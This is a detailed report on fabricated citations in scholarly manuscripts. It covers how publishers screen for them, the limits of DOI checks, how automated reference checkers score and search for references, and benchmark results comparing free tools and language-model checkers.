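For most journals, checking references at both submission and acceptance seems best, because reference lists change in between. Reviewers often ask authors to cite more work, and Topaz's own fake reference may have been added in a late round of revision. The second check should take very little work if the journal keeps the results of the first, since it then only has to look up the references that have changed.

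Production, when staff turn the accepted manuscript into its published form, is the last chance to check references before publication. Copy-editors correct the format of the references, and software attaches identifiers and links to them. A reference that the software cannot match is suspect, and staff could query it with little extra work. But if the software attaches the nearest identifier instead, a fake reference looks more genuine than before. The commenter on Retraction Watch's report suspected that this had happened to many of the fakes in the audit. An editor who learns of a fake during production also faces an awkward choice between reopening the decision to accept the paper and letting the author quietly replace the reference.

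If a false reference is not caught before publication, readers lose time looking for the source. A psychologist at an English hospital could not find two of the references in Atallah's article and asked the hospital's librarian, Jessica Waite, for help. Waite looked in the journal issues where they should have been, found different articles, and then searched for the rest of the list. The publisher, Springer Nature, started an investigation. Atallah sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 sources, but its reporters could verify only four. Atallah later sent a list of 25, all of which appeared to be real.

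Journals can be slow to correct even a single fake reference. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn't updated article with fake reference* (2026) describes a November 2025 paper that cites a non-existent *Nature* article and credits it to one of Retraction Watch's founders. A year later, the journal had still not updated the paper.

### What publishers say they do

When Naddaf and Quill approached five large publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley), all five replied that they check references during screening and editing. That could mean looking up every reference or only having a copy-editor correct the punctuation. Their checks in 2025 were not sufficient, because each of the five had more than five publications in Nature's sample with references that the journalists could not validate.

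The table draws on statements to Naddaf and Quill (April 2026), to Retraction Watch (March and May 2026) and to 林 (July 2026).

| Publisher | Reference checks in use | Under exploration | Rule for submissions with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier | During screening and editing | Not stated | Not stated |
| Frontiers | In-house AI tool at submission | Not stated | Not stated |
| IOP Publishing | Veracity, on submissions to all the journals it owns | Not stated | Not stated |
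| Lancet group | Automated screening at submission, further checks during editing | Better detection methods, jointly with other publishers | Rejects, even after acceptance |
| PLOS | Not stated | Screening across all its journals | Not stated |
| Sage | During screening and editing | Not stated | May reject, or ask for revision if the conclusions stand and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Springer Nature | During screening and editing | Detection of hallucinated references | Withdraws the submission |
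| Taylor & Francis | During screening and editing | Investing in technology and specialist staff | Returns to author; usually rejects if more than a small proportion of references is affected or the paper's integrity suffers |
| Wiley | During screening and editing | Not stated | Asks the author to clarify minor issues |

The Lancet group has given the clearest account of its checks. Sabine Kleinert, its deputy editor responsible for research integrity across the journals, said that automated screening flags references in new submissions that can't be confirmed in existing databases. Editors later run further checks and look up anything that seems doubtful. If they find inappropriate hallucinated references, they reject the paper, even if they had initially accepted it. Where the problem is widespread, they may also contact the authors' institution and recommend better teaching about AI.

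Kleinert warned that current tools cannot always identify highly realistic AI-generated citations. Realism should not matter much when a tool simply looks up each title in a database, since a convincing fake is no more likely to be there than an absurd one. The warning makes more sense for fakes that closely resemble a real paper, or for works so obscure that failing to find them proves little.

The publishers' rules differ most for a manuscript with only one or two fake references, which is probably the usual case. Springer Nature says it withdraws such a submission. Taylor & Francis would normally send it back for repair, unless the fakes undermine the whole paper. It has not said how many references count as "a small proportion", so two of its editors could treat the same manuscript differently. At least one of them, Alison Johnston, already goes further than the publisher by barring authors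 from resubmitting the work to her journal. She uses iThenticate, a plagiarism checker, to look for references that match published bibliographies only partly or in unusual ways, then checks those by hand. Editors who already have plagiarism software could use this method now.

A strict rule achieves little if the publisher has no good way of finding fakes. In March 2026 Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Retraction Watch that the company was "actively exploring" the matter. He said it was more complex than it looks because authors format references differently and often leave out DOIs, and simple tools produce false positives. Springer Nature had launched a tool a year earlier, but it checks for irrelevant references rather than fake ones.

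Having a tool doesn't guarantee that a publisher will catch fabricated references, either. In the most extreme paper Topaz described to 林, published in an open-access oncology journal in 2025, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated. According to a headline in 林's newspaper, the publisher was Frontiers. The paper may have gone through before Frontiers' tool looked for fabricated references. Even so, a publisher's statement that it screens submissions is weak evidence of how many fakes it stops, and none of the statements in the table includes a measured detection rate.

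Elsevier and Wiley could add a reference lookup to their large screening systems, if they have not already done so. *Elsevier expands article submission screening tool to strengthen research credibility* (2026), a press release of 18 March, describes a tool called Check Integrity that now covers nearly 2,000 journals. It screens submissions automatically and passes possible problems to specialist analysts, much as a reference check would. However, the release's only examples of what it detects are unauthorised changes of authorship and editors' conflicts of interest. Research Information's *Wiley adds AI image fraud detection to Research Exchange* reports that Wiley's publishing platform has more than 25 integrity checks and has added image screening. Elsevier, Wiley, Springer Nature, IEEE and Sage did not answer Retraction Watch's questions about the audit in May, but The Lancet's embargo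 gave them little time.

### Shared systems for smaller publishers

Small publishers are unlikely to build their own system, so they need a shared one. The obvious candidate is the STM Integrity Hub, through which publishers run common screening tools on their submissions. STM (2026) reports that, as of September 2025, more than 50 publishers used the Hub to screen 200,000 papers a month with 20 tools. It intercepted about 1,000 submissions a month, or 0.5%, as suspected paper mill products.

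STM's summary of the Hub does not mention any check that references exist. Since at least 2024, the Hub has offered an option to search for a manuscript's references in the Retraction Watch database (The Scholarly Kitchen, *The Research Integrity Hub*, 2024). This finds citations of retracted papers but would miss invented papers, because they have never been retracted. STM's members can join the Hub automatically, and other publishers can apply. STM sets fees by the number of submissions a publisher receives.

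A commercial agreement may matter more than any of the publishers' statements. Hansen (2026), in *Grounded AI Partners with Silverchair to Bring Veracity’s Citation Analysis*, announced on 29 September that Veracity would become available inside ScholarOne Manuscripts, a system many journals use to manage submissions. Editors would see Veracity's results next to ScholarOne's existing integrity checks before sending a manuscript to reviewers. This is very close to what Topaz's team asked for in May. The announcement comes from the companies that sell the product, and editors still have to read the flags and act on them. But journals that already use ScholarOne should no longer need their own technical project to start using Veracity.

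### Requiring a DOI for every reference

Several readers who commented on Retraction Watch's report of the audit proposed a simpler check, in which authors would supply a DOI or link for every reference and the journal would treat a reference as fake if its DOI or link did not work. This would take little effort and would catch some fakes, because language models often invent DOIs. Naddaf and Quill show an AI-generated reference to a non-existent review of mental health treatments. Its DOI begins in the same way as genuine DOIs from the journal it names, but does not link to anything.

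*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) introduced a collection of 2,526 good and bad references for comparing checking tools. One of the tools tested checked only whether each DOI worked. On a public portion of 1,119 references, it caught 21.8% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the good ones. Some of the bad references were real works with incorrect details, such as the wrong conference, which a DOI check cannot detect, so the detection rate for pure fabrications could be quite different. The false positive rate is a problem in any case, because a manuscript with 40 genuine references would get one or two false flags on average.

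A working DOI can also lead to the wrong paper, as the mismatched identifiers in the audit did. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley quotes a published paper's reference to an article on thyroid nodules in *Cancer Cytopathology*. The DOI leads to a different article, and the one on thyroid nodules does not seem to exist.

A real paper can also be cited with a DOI that does not work. Morley found this with a clinical trial on using LED light to reduce sensitivity after tooth bleaching. Typing mistakes and software that misreads a document can cause this, and DOIs sometimes become obsolete when a journal changes hands. Morley, whose company Grounded AI sells a more thorough check, concludes that a valid DOI is necessary but not sufficient. However, the tooth-bleaching example suggests that a valid DOI is not necessary, at least as a test of whether the paper exists.

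A journal that refused references without a DOI would have rejected 54% of the genuine references in HALLMARK. Kim and colleagues took those references mostly from machine learning conferences. Recent medical papers would have DOIs much more often, but reports, guidelines and older books often have none. A Retraction Watch commenter pointed out that the Lancet letter's own reference list has no DOIs.

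Another commenter wanted to go further and have authors submit only DOIs, with the journal retrieving the titles and authors from Crossref. (Books and web pages would have other identifiers.) This would keep invented titles out of print. But a wrong DOI would bring in a real paper unrelated to the text, and the editor could no longer catch the error by comparing the author's title with the record. The fabricated reference would become an unsupported citation, which is harder to detect. A strict rule could also lead authors who cannot find a DOI to ask a chatbot for one.

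It still makes sense to ask for a DOI wherever one exists. With a DOI, the software can go straight to a single record and compare its title and authors with those in the manuscript, instead of choosing among similar titles. Graf and Weber-Boer both name missing DOIs as one reason automated checking is difficult. Many authors could easily supply them, because reference managers usually store the DOI along with the title.

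## How an automated reference check works

Comparing a reference with a database record is fairly simple. Most mistakes come from misreading the reference list or from treating a search that found nothing as proof that the work does not exist.

### Extracting the reference list

The software first finds the reference list and separates the entries. How hard this is depends on the file format. XML, which many journals use to archive papers, labels each reference and often each part of it. Authors who write in LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and computing, usually keep their references in a separate file with labelled fields. A Word file consists mostly of ordinary paragraphs, so the software has to look for a heading such as "References" and read what follows. *CITECHECK* (Lee, 2026) describes a tool that handles both LaTeX and Word files.

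PDFs cause the most trouble. A PDF stores the position of each character on the page but often nothing to show where a reference begins, so the software has to work that out from the layout. Columns, page breaks and line numbers can all cause errors. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a free tool that checks a paper in about seven seconds on a recent laptop, with six of those seconds spent reading the PDF.

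If this step fails, the software may search for half a title, or for two references run together, and find nothing. Badly extracted titles were one of the two main reasons real works went unmatched in the study by Zhao and colleagues. An editor can often spot the problem because the title in the tool's report breaks off mid-phrase or runs into a page number.

A reference check should avoid PDFs where possible. Zhao and colleagues took the references for 61% of the arXiv papers they studied from LaTeX files and used PDFs only for the rest. Journals often receive a Word or LaTeX file with the submission and could take the references from that.

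### Splitting each reference into fields

Next, the software divides each entry into authors, title, venue (the journal, conference or publisher), year and identifier. Fixed patterns fail on some entries because citation styles put these parts in different orders, and a title can itself contain a full stop or a year. Sakai and colleagues instead use a small trained model that assigns each word to one of 18 field types.

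*Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split each reference into its parts, and falls back on fixed patterns if the model fails. A language model handles odd formats well, but it may split the same reference differently on two runs, which can change the verdict.

Small errors in converting references can look like the author's mistakes. Kim and colleagues built a checking tool called bibtex-updater alongside their HALLMARK collection, and also tested it on references written by ChatGPT. Their conversion program dropped the last author from entries of the form "A, B, & C", so the tool flagged good references for having incomplete author lists and caught some bad ones for the wrong reason.

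A missing field can also let a fake reference through. If Neralla and colleagues' tool cannot find the authors in an entry, it uses the title's score in place of the authors' score, so a convincing title counts twice. When they tested the tool on 100 known fakes, it passed six, including two with no extracted authors. A missing field should lower the confidence score or send the reference to a person.

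### Looking up the identifier

If the entry has a DOI or PMID, the software requests the matching record and compares its fields with the entry. If they agree, the reference is valid. If the record describes another work or the DOI does not exist, the cited paper may still be real, so the software searches for its title.

Publishers' websites often block automated visitors, so a check may fail to open a paper's page even when the DOI is valid. Bibtex-updater therefore counts a DOI as non-existent only if the central DOI system rejects it.

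Some references carry several identifiers, such as a DOI and an arXiv number. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether they all lead to the same work. Language models often mix details from several papers, so identifiers that lead to different papers are a warning sign.

The comparison has to allow for harmless differences. A journal may publish an article online in December and in print in January, so a citation could reasonably give either year. A preprint and its journal version differ in venue and often in year. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that some references looked partly wrong only because they cited the preprint while OpenAlex held the published version, or the other way round.

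Abbreviations cause false flags too. Bibtex-updater has a list of alternative names for 17 major machine learning venues, but it doesn't match "Proc. Natl. Acad. Sci. U.S.A." to the journal's full name because the two look too different. Medical reference lists are full of such abbreviations, and they usually give authors' initials instead of first names. A medical journal needs a tool that expands the abbreviations and treats "Okafor N" as compatible with "Ngozi Okafor".

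### Searching by title

If the reference has no usable identifier, the software searches a database for the title. The search should be loose, because the reference may contain errors. Samsonau's tool searches by title and first author's surname and retrieves up to ten candidates. It compares years only after retrieving them, because filtering the search by year would exclude the right paper whenever the reference has the wrong year.

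In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) used a stricter check on citations in chatbots' answers about orthodontics. They searched PubMed for the first author, the year and the first six words of the title as an exact phrase, then tried the title alone. This makes a wrong match less likely, but one wrong word near the start of a title could make the search miss a real paper.

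Even a good search will miss several kinds of genuine work:

- Translated works, which caused false flags at ICLR too. The translated title shares few words with the original one. A DOI avoids the problem. Otherwise the software can search by author, year and page numbers.
- Books. Article databases cover them unevenly. Samsonau's tool looks them up in Open Library by ISBN, the number that identifies a book, or in the Library of Congress catalogue.
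- Grey literature, meaning guidelines, reports and other documents from outside ordinary academic publishing. Often only a web search will find these.
- Very recent papers. The databases may not have added them yet. Repeating the search at acceptance, a few months later, will settle many of these cases.

A failed search is much stronger evidence against some references than against others. An article supposedly published in a large medical journal in 2019 should be easy to find, but failing to find a health ministry's report from the same year means very little.

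### Measuring how similar two titles are

The search usually returns something, so the software has to decide whether the closest title is the one the author meant. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Abbonato (2026), in *CheckIfExist*, converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1:

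similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer title)

Before comparing the titles, Abbonato's tool changes capitals to lower case and removes everything except letters and digits.

If a reference has the invented title "Early walking and delirium after hip-fracture repair" and the closest real title is "Early walking after hip-fracture repair", the two titles have 45 and 34 letters, not counting spaces and hyphens. Deleting the 11 letters of "and delirium" turns the first into the second, so the similarity is 1 − 11/45 = 0.76.

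The table adds two more hypothetical pairs.

| Title in the manuscript | Closest title in the database | Edits | Similarity | What the reference is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early walking and delirium after hip-fracture repair | Early walking after hip-fracture repair | 11 | 0.76 | Invented |
| Early walking after hip-fracture repair | Early walking after hip-fracture repair: a randomised trial | 16 | 0.68 | Genuine, without its subtitle |
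| Early walking after knee-fracture repair: a randomised trial | Early walking after hip-fracture repair: a randomised trial | 4 | 0.92 | Invented |

The genuine reference has the lowest score of the three. Sakai and colleagues accept a match at 0.9 or above, a threshold that would flag the genuine reference and still pass the invented knee trial. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 would pass the genuine reference, but also both invented ones. Raising it to 0.95 would flag the knee trial, but also a genuine 34-letter title with two mistyped letters. Near-copies of long titles are harder to catch, because one changed word is a smaller share of the title.

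*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) uses a different measure, which compares the words in the two titles and gives a full score if one title contains all the words of the other. This would correctly match the reference without its subtitle, but it would also give a full score to the invented delirium title, which contains every word of the real one.

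Checking fields other than the title helps to catch fakes. Among Neralla and colleagues' 100 known fakes, the average similarity to the closest real paper was 62 out of 100 for titles but only 8 for authors, where the software could extract them. Their tool gives the title 60% of the weight and the authors 25%, though they concede that authors should count for more than the title when the aim is to catch fakes.

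Zhao, Tang and Qian combine the fields as follows:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.20 × authors + 0.15 × year + 0.05 × venue

Each field gets a score from 0 to 1. For example, an exact year scores 1, a year that is off by one scores 0.5, and any other year scores 0. The check labels a reference as existing if it scores 0.85 or above, fabricated if it scores below 0.60, and "unresolved" if it scores in between. Two thresholds are a sensible response to the problem in the table, because a single threshold would force every doubtful reference to be labeled either existing or fabricated.

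A weighted sum lets strong matches in some fields make up for a mismatch in another. A reference with entirely wrong authors still scores 0.80 if everything else matches. Samsonau multiplies the field scores instead, so one serious mismatch lowers the whole score. However, this also lowers the score of a genuine reference with one badly garbled field.

*CiteAudit* (2026) criticises this approach as brittle because comparing fields one by one often fails when a reference is incomplete or subtly altered. That seems right for the difficult cases, but the objection is weaker for most references, which match a real record on nearly every field.

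### Searching more than one database

No database is complete, so most tools query several, either in sequence, stopping at the first good match, or all at once, as Lee's tool does. The rule for combining the results matters a great deal.

Kim and colleagues tested this by looking up the same references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. When they flagged every reference whose title was missing from at least one database, they wrongly flagged 73% of the good references. Requiring the title to be missing from all three reduced this to 5%. Real papers are often absent from one database, so a title missing from only one is weak evidence of a bad reference.

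The stricter rule caught only 25% of the bad references, compared with 84% for the looser one, mainly because a search for the title alone cannot detect a real work cited with the wrong authors or venue. The software therefore needs to treat a work as missing only when no suitable database contains it, and to compare the other fields whenever a title matches.

Abbonato's tool adds up to ten points to a reference's score when several databases confirm the authors. But OpenAlex takes much of its data from Crossref and PubMed, so an error in either can reappear in OpenAlex. Agreement between these databases is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent sources.

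### Passing the doubtful cases to a language model

Fixed rules can settle most references but are less reliable for translated titles, missing subtitles and reports on government websites. A language model with web search can handle many of these. A two-stage cascade applies the rules first and sends only the unresolved references to the language model.

Kim and colleagues built such a cascade with bibtex-updater as the first stage. The rules settled 882 of 1,119 test references and sent the other 237, about a fifth, to the language model, which could make up to five searches for each. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* describes a similar arrangement, in which a small GPT model searches the web for any reference that OpenAlex confirms only partly or not at all. People who checked a sample agreed with 93% of the verdicts.

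Giving every reference to the language model and skipping the rules would cost more, make the results harder to reproduce, and probably produce more false flags. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models that could search databases tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Without search, many models flagged real papers because the papers had appeared after the models' training data ended.

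A cascade limits this damage because it doesn't send the language model any references that the rules have confirmed. But if the rules accept a fake reference or flag a good one, no later stage corrects the mistake. The rules should therefore settle only very clear cases, even if that means sending more references to the language model.

The share of references passed to the language model also depends on the field. Kim and colleagues tried the tool on 152 genuine biomedical references from 2021 to 2023, and the rules could settle only 29% of them. The developers had tuned the rules to machine learning papers, whose references have full author names, a single year and standard venue names. A medical publisher that used this cascade unchanged would send most of its references to the model.

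Some developers don't use language models for this part of the check. Sakai and colleagues point out that conferences may restrict the use of these models in peer review and that the models can themselves hallucinate. Samsonau uses one to judge whether a source supports a claim, but not to decide whether the source exists. A journal that uses one for this should have it return the records and web pages behind its verdict, so that an editor can check them quickly.

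### Four verdicts, including "cannot decide"

The software should return one of four verdicts. A reference is valid if a record matches it on all the important fields. It contains a reference error if the work clearly exists but some detail is wrong, and the software can then suggest the correction. "Not found" should mean that every search ran properly, in databases that ought to contain such a work, and returned nothing close enough. In all other cases, the software should report that it cannot decide.

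Not every tool can leave a reference undecided. The pipeline in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* confirms a reference if it scores at least 80 in one of three databases and classifies all others as hallucinated. This rule is simple, but it groups invented papers with government reports and with references the software failed to read.

Lookups that never finish, for instance because the connection failed, can greatly change how many hallucinations a check reports. Allaf and Ozcan separated these from lookups that finished but found no match in any database. When they counted both as hallucinated citations, 449 of 500 chatbot answers contained a hallucination of some kind. When they counted only citations with no match, the number fell to 371. The other 78 answers had been included only because a lookup had failed.

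Databases limit how many requests a user can make, and a tool that checks hundreds of manuscripts for a journal can easily reach the limit. When Semantic Scholar rejects a request from Neralla and colleagues' tool, the reference can get a score of zero, the same as an invented one. Semantic Scholar also refused Kim and colleagues access during testing, and they warn that a tool that treats a rejected request as "no record" will flag good references.

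Counting the undecided references as valid is no better. Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 of their pipeline's verdicts by hand, including 35 that it had left unresolved. Of these, 16 were fabricated, four were real, and the human checkers could not settle the other 15 either. Treating all 35 as valid would have let 16 fakes through, while treating them all as fabricated would have condemned at least four real works. (Language models had written all these references, so fakes were far more common than in an ordinary manuscript.)

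Abstention makes a tool's performance harder to judge. Bibtex-updater abstained on 14% of the test references. If those count as valid, it caught 82% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones. If they count as flagged, it caught 99% and wrongly flagged 14%. A tool could also look nearly perfect by deciding only the easiest cases, so a journal comparing tools should ask what share of references each one decides and how often it is right.

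The software is more useful if it also reports why it could not confirm or reject a reference, because the remedy depends on the cause. If a connection failed, the software only has to try again. A garbled entry requires a better source file, and a person probably has to check an obscure report. Lee's tool separates references it has not checked from those it has checked without a clear result.

### One invented reference from start to finish

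Suppose that a submitted Word file contains this entry, followed by a working DOI:

17\. Okafor N, Lind P. Early walking and delirium after hip-fracture repair. J Fract Recov. 2023;14(2):101–9.

The names and works in this example are invented. Entry 17 in the reference list cites a paper that does not exist, but the two authors it lists did publish a paper on early walking in 2019. The software finds the heading "References", separates entry 17 from the other entries and splits it into fields. It then retrieves the record for the entry's DOI. That record does not match the entry, so the software searches for the title.

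| Field | Manuscript | Record behind the DOI | Closest record by title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Okafor N, Lind P | Rana Haddad, Claire Moreau | Ngozi Okafor, Per Lind |
| Title | Early walking and delirium after hip-fracture repair | Knee pain in long-distance runners | Early walking after hip-fracture repair |
| Venue | J Fract Recov | Sports Injury Reports | Journal of Fracture Recovery |
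| Year | 2023 | 2021 | 2019 |

The DOI works, but its record disagrees with the manuscript on every field.

The record from the title search is much closer. The authors match once the software reduces their first names to initials, and the venue matches once it expands the abbreviation. The year is off by four and scores 0. With the title similarity of 0.76 from the earlier calculation, Zhao, Tang and Qian's formula gives

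0.60 × 0.76 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.71

This falls between their two thresholds, so the reference is doubtful. With their own word-based measure, the title would score 1 and the total would be 0.85, just enough for the pipeline to accept an invented paper as real.

The software now searches other databases, which return the same 2019 paper and no closer match. It passes the reference to the language model, which searches the web and finds the journal's contents page for volume 14, issue 2. That page lists a different article on pages 101 to 109.

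Either the cited paper was invented or someone badly garbled a reference to the 2019 paper. The software cannot determine which, but it has found no paper with the cited title. It should return "not found", attach the 2019 paper as a possible intended source, and note that the DOI belongs to a different work. An editor can then ask the author a precise question.

### Identifiers first or titles first

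The example began with the DOI. Samsonau's tool and the pipeline in *Where Fake Citations Are Made* also start from identifiers. Sakai and colleagues start from titles instead, as do Zhao and colleagues in their study of 111 million references.

Starting with identifiers is faster and more exact than starting with titles. According to Samsonau, OpenAlex can return the records for up to 200 DOIs in one request, so a manuscript with 50 DOIs needs one request, while searching by title takes at least 50. Abbonato's tool, which waits 0.8 seconds between references to stay within the databases' limits, would take at least 40 seconds to check 50 references. An identifier also leads directly to the cited work even if it is a translation or the reference omits its subtitle.

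A check that starts with titles works for references that have no identifier, and a wrong DOI cannot send the search to the wrong paper. It can also run offline. Sakai and colleagues' tool compares titles with a downloaded copy of its databases, so nothing from a confidential manuscript leaves the computer. However, the result depends heavily on the similarity threshold, and a tool that checks only titles will not detect a DOI that belongs to another paper.

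Sakai and colleagues prefer titles because many references lack a DOI and the web pages that DOIs link to vary too much for software to read them reliably. The first reason is a good one in computer science, where many conference papers have no DOI. The second is weaker, because software can usually get the same details from Crossref in a standard format.

Most recent medical articles have a DOI, so it seems best for a medical journal to start with the identifier and search by title if it is missing, does not work or leads to a different paper. Samsonau describes using the title search for references without identifiers. Using it after a mismatch as well would keep the tool from treating a genuine paper with a mistyped DOI as a fake.

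## The tools on offer and how accurate they are

Several free tools check reference lists, and companies sell the same service to publishers. Most of these tools catch most bad references, but they also flag good ones. In a test of five free tools, the one with the fewest false alarms still wrongly flagged 28% of the good references.

### Five free tools

Badalova and Mayr, at GESIS, a German social science institute, compared five tools that anyone can download or use online. In the table, BibTeX is the format in which LaTeX users store references, DBLP is an index of computer science papers, and the ACL Anthology is an archive of papers on language technology.

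| Tool | Developer | Accepts | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Abbonato | PDF or Word file, single references, BibTeX | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex |
| HalluCiteChecker | Sakai and colleagues | PDF | Downloaded copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP |
| Hallucinator | G. Bianchini | PDF | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, arXiv, DBLP, PubMed, Europe PMC and others |
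| HalRef | David Jurgens | PDF in ACL's format, BibTeX | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex |
| RefChecker | Mark Russinovich | PDF, LaTeX, BibTeX, plain text, arXiv links | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology, then the web for suspicious cases |

For a medical journal, the last column matters most. Hallucinator is the only one of the five that searches PubMed directly, though OpenAlex includes PubMed's records. HalluCiteChecker, by Sakai and colleagues, comes with databases of computing papers and preprints, so it would flag most of the genuine references in a surgical paper. Users can add their own list of titles, and a medical publisher would have to do so for the tool to be useful.

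CheckIfExist seems likely to raise false alarms about authors. It searches Crossref first. If the best match scores below 70 out of 100 or differs from the reference in any way, it queries the other two databases and compares the three author lists. Abbonato's published algorithm treats a name as possibly invented if it is missing from any of the three lists. Taken literally, if Semantic Scholar has no record of a paper, the tool would flag all of that paper's authors. Abbonato chose the thresholds by experiment, but Kim and colleagues note that the tool came without test data or error rates.

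Jurgens, who wrote HalRef, also co-wrote ACL's statement about the accepted papers it removed for fake references. RefChecker shares its name with an older Amazon tool that does a different job.

CheckIfExist came out in February 2026 and HalluCiteChecker in April, both before the Lancet audit. Hallucinator was online within a week of the audit, so its developer had almost certainly started work on it before the audit.

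### Services for publishers and authors

Grounded AI's Veracity was also on the market before the audit, though the deal to build it into ScholarOne came in September. Nature's journalists confirmed problems in 65 of the 100 publications that Veracity ranked as most suspicious, but this check covered only the worst cases, so it doesn't show how many fakes the tool missed. The company's own comparison of submissions with publications counts the tool's flags rather than confirmed errors.

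Molecular Connections offers Integrity Manager, and WisPaper offers TrueCite. The tests described below do not cover either service or Veracity, so a buyer would have to rely on the vendor's own figures or run a trial. *CiteAudit* objects that most checking systems are proprietary and that their makers have released neither the method nor a large set of test references. It tested one commercial service, GPTZero, which performed poorly.

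A high detection rate means little without a false positive rate. Neralla and colleagues tested their free checker only on known fakes, so a tool that flagged everything would have got a perfect score. They acknowledge that they could not measure a false positive rate this way and say the next test should include both good and bad references.

Detectors of AI-written text are no substitute for a reference check because, as Badalova and Mayr point out, they do not look up whether a reference exists.

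### Testing the free tools side by side

In July 2026, Badalova and Mayr published a test of the five free tools on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33. The rates below follow from their counts.

| Tool | Bad references caught, of 33 | Detection rate | Good references flagged, of 71 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
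| RefChecker | 32 | 97% | 36 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 94% | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 88% | 28 | 39% |
| HalRef | 24 | 73% | 53 | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 55% | 20 | 28% |

These false positive rates are all too high for a journal to act on a flag without checking it. RefChecker would wrongly flag about 20 references in a manuscript with 40 good ones.

HalRef did no better than chance, flagging good references slightly more often than bad ones. This result may understate its accuracy, because it is designed for PDFs in ACL's two-column format. The researchers gave each tool whatever kinds of input it supported, so the five did not all work from the same material. They also name inaccurate extraction from PDFs as a common problem, so the tools might raise fewer false alarms on cleaner input.

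The test counted references with wrong authors, venues or DOIs as problems, along with references that nobody could verify. HalluCiteChecker compares only titles, so some of its 15 misses may be references with real titles but wrong authors. The published results do not show how many of the 33 were fabricated by the Lancet audit's definition, which is the figure an editor would most want.

The sample is also small, with only 33 bad references, so HalluCiteChecker's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%. Of those 33, 26 came from a single document, so one unusual reference list could have skewed the whole table. The results for RefChecker and CheckIfExist differ by only one bad reference and two good ones, too small a difference to favor either tool. Still, it seems safe to conclude that these tools flag a great many good references.

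### HALLMARK

HALLMARK, which Kim and colleagues first released in July 2026 and later revised, is much larger. Of its 2,526 entries, 1,036 are good and 1,490 have one of 14 types of error. The good entries are nearly all papers from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the bad ones by altering real references, for instance by giving a paper another paper's authors or changing "Attention Is All You Need" to "Attention Is All You Want". Only 108 of the bad entries are fakes that people had found in real-world use.

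The table shows results on the 513 good and 606 bad references in the main public portion. "From memory" means the language model could not search and relied on what it learned in training.

| Checker | Date of run | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | May 2026 | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | May 2026 | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | September 2026 | 90.6% | 15.4% |
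| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | September 2026 | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.4, from memory | May 2026 | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | May 2026 | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | May 2026 | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | May 2026 | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater alone | May 2026 | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Cascade: bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | September 2026 | 99.0% | 3.7% |

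Several checkers catch about nine in ten bad references, so detection rates are little help in choosing a checker. False positive rates differ far more. Among the thirteen checkers that Kim and colleagues did not help design and that worked without search tools, they range from 4.3% for DOI lookup to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Nearly all the references in a real manuscript are good, so how much work a tool makes for an editor depends largely on its false positive rate.

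Models still made many errors when they could search. GPT-5.1 caught more bad references with access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, but it often treated one failed search as proof that a reference was bad, and it flagged nearly half of the good ones. Sonnet 4.6 got worse, wrongly flagging 43.1% of good references when it had the option of using bibtex-updater, compared with 12.7% when it worked from memory in runs made the same month.

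Small models that a journal could run cheaply on its own machines did worst. Four versions of the open model Qwen3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each flagged more than 95% of the references, good and bad, and usually reported 95% confidence.

These figures will date quickly. GPT-5.1's training data ends in September 2024, and all the big developers have released newer models since the May runs. A model can also change while keeping the same name. Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the good references in May and 15.4% in September, with the same test and prompt. The researchers reached it through an intermediary service and attributed the difference to changes on the provider's side. A journal that relies on a hosted model should therefore repeat its tests periodically.

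The wording of the prompt also affects accuracy. On a sample of 150 references, a shorter prompt cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58% to 21% but also lowered the detection rate from 91% to 72%. The models' ranking hardly changed.

### Why the cascade's score is a best case

The cascade had a detection rate of 99.0% and a false positive rate of 3.7%, which would be good enough for many journals. However, Kim and colleagues call this an upper bound and leave the cascade out of their rankings, because they developed its first stage, bibtex-updater, alongside the test. The tool's capabilities influenced the list of error types, and the checks used to label each entry partly mirror the tool's own steps. The tool may do worse on errors its makers did not have in mind.

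They offer one piece of evidence that bibtex-updater does not just reproduce their assumptions. In a later audit, they found 52 real papers that they had mislabelled as bad, and the tool had accepted 40 of them. This is only mildly reassuring, because the audit found the mistakes by looking the papers up in databases, which is also how the tool works.

The way good references were chosen probably also makes the cascade look more accurate than it is. To count as good, a paper had to appear in at least two databases with matching authors and venue. This rule makes the labels reliable but excludes the reports, old books and obscure articles that a database check is most likely to flag.

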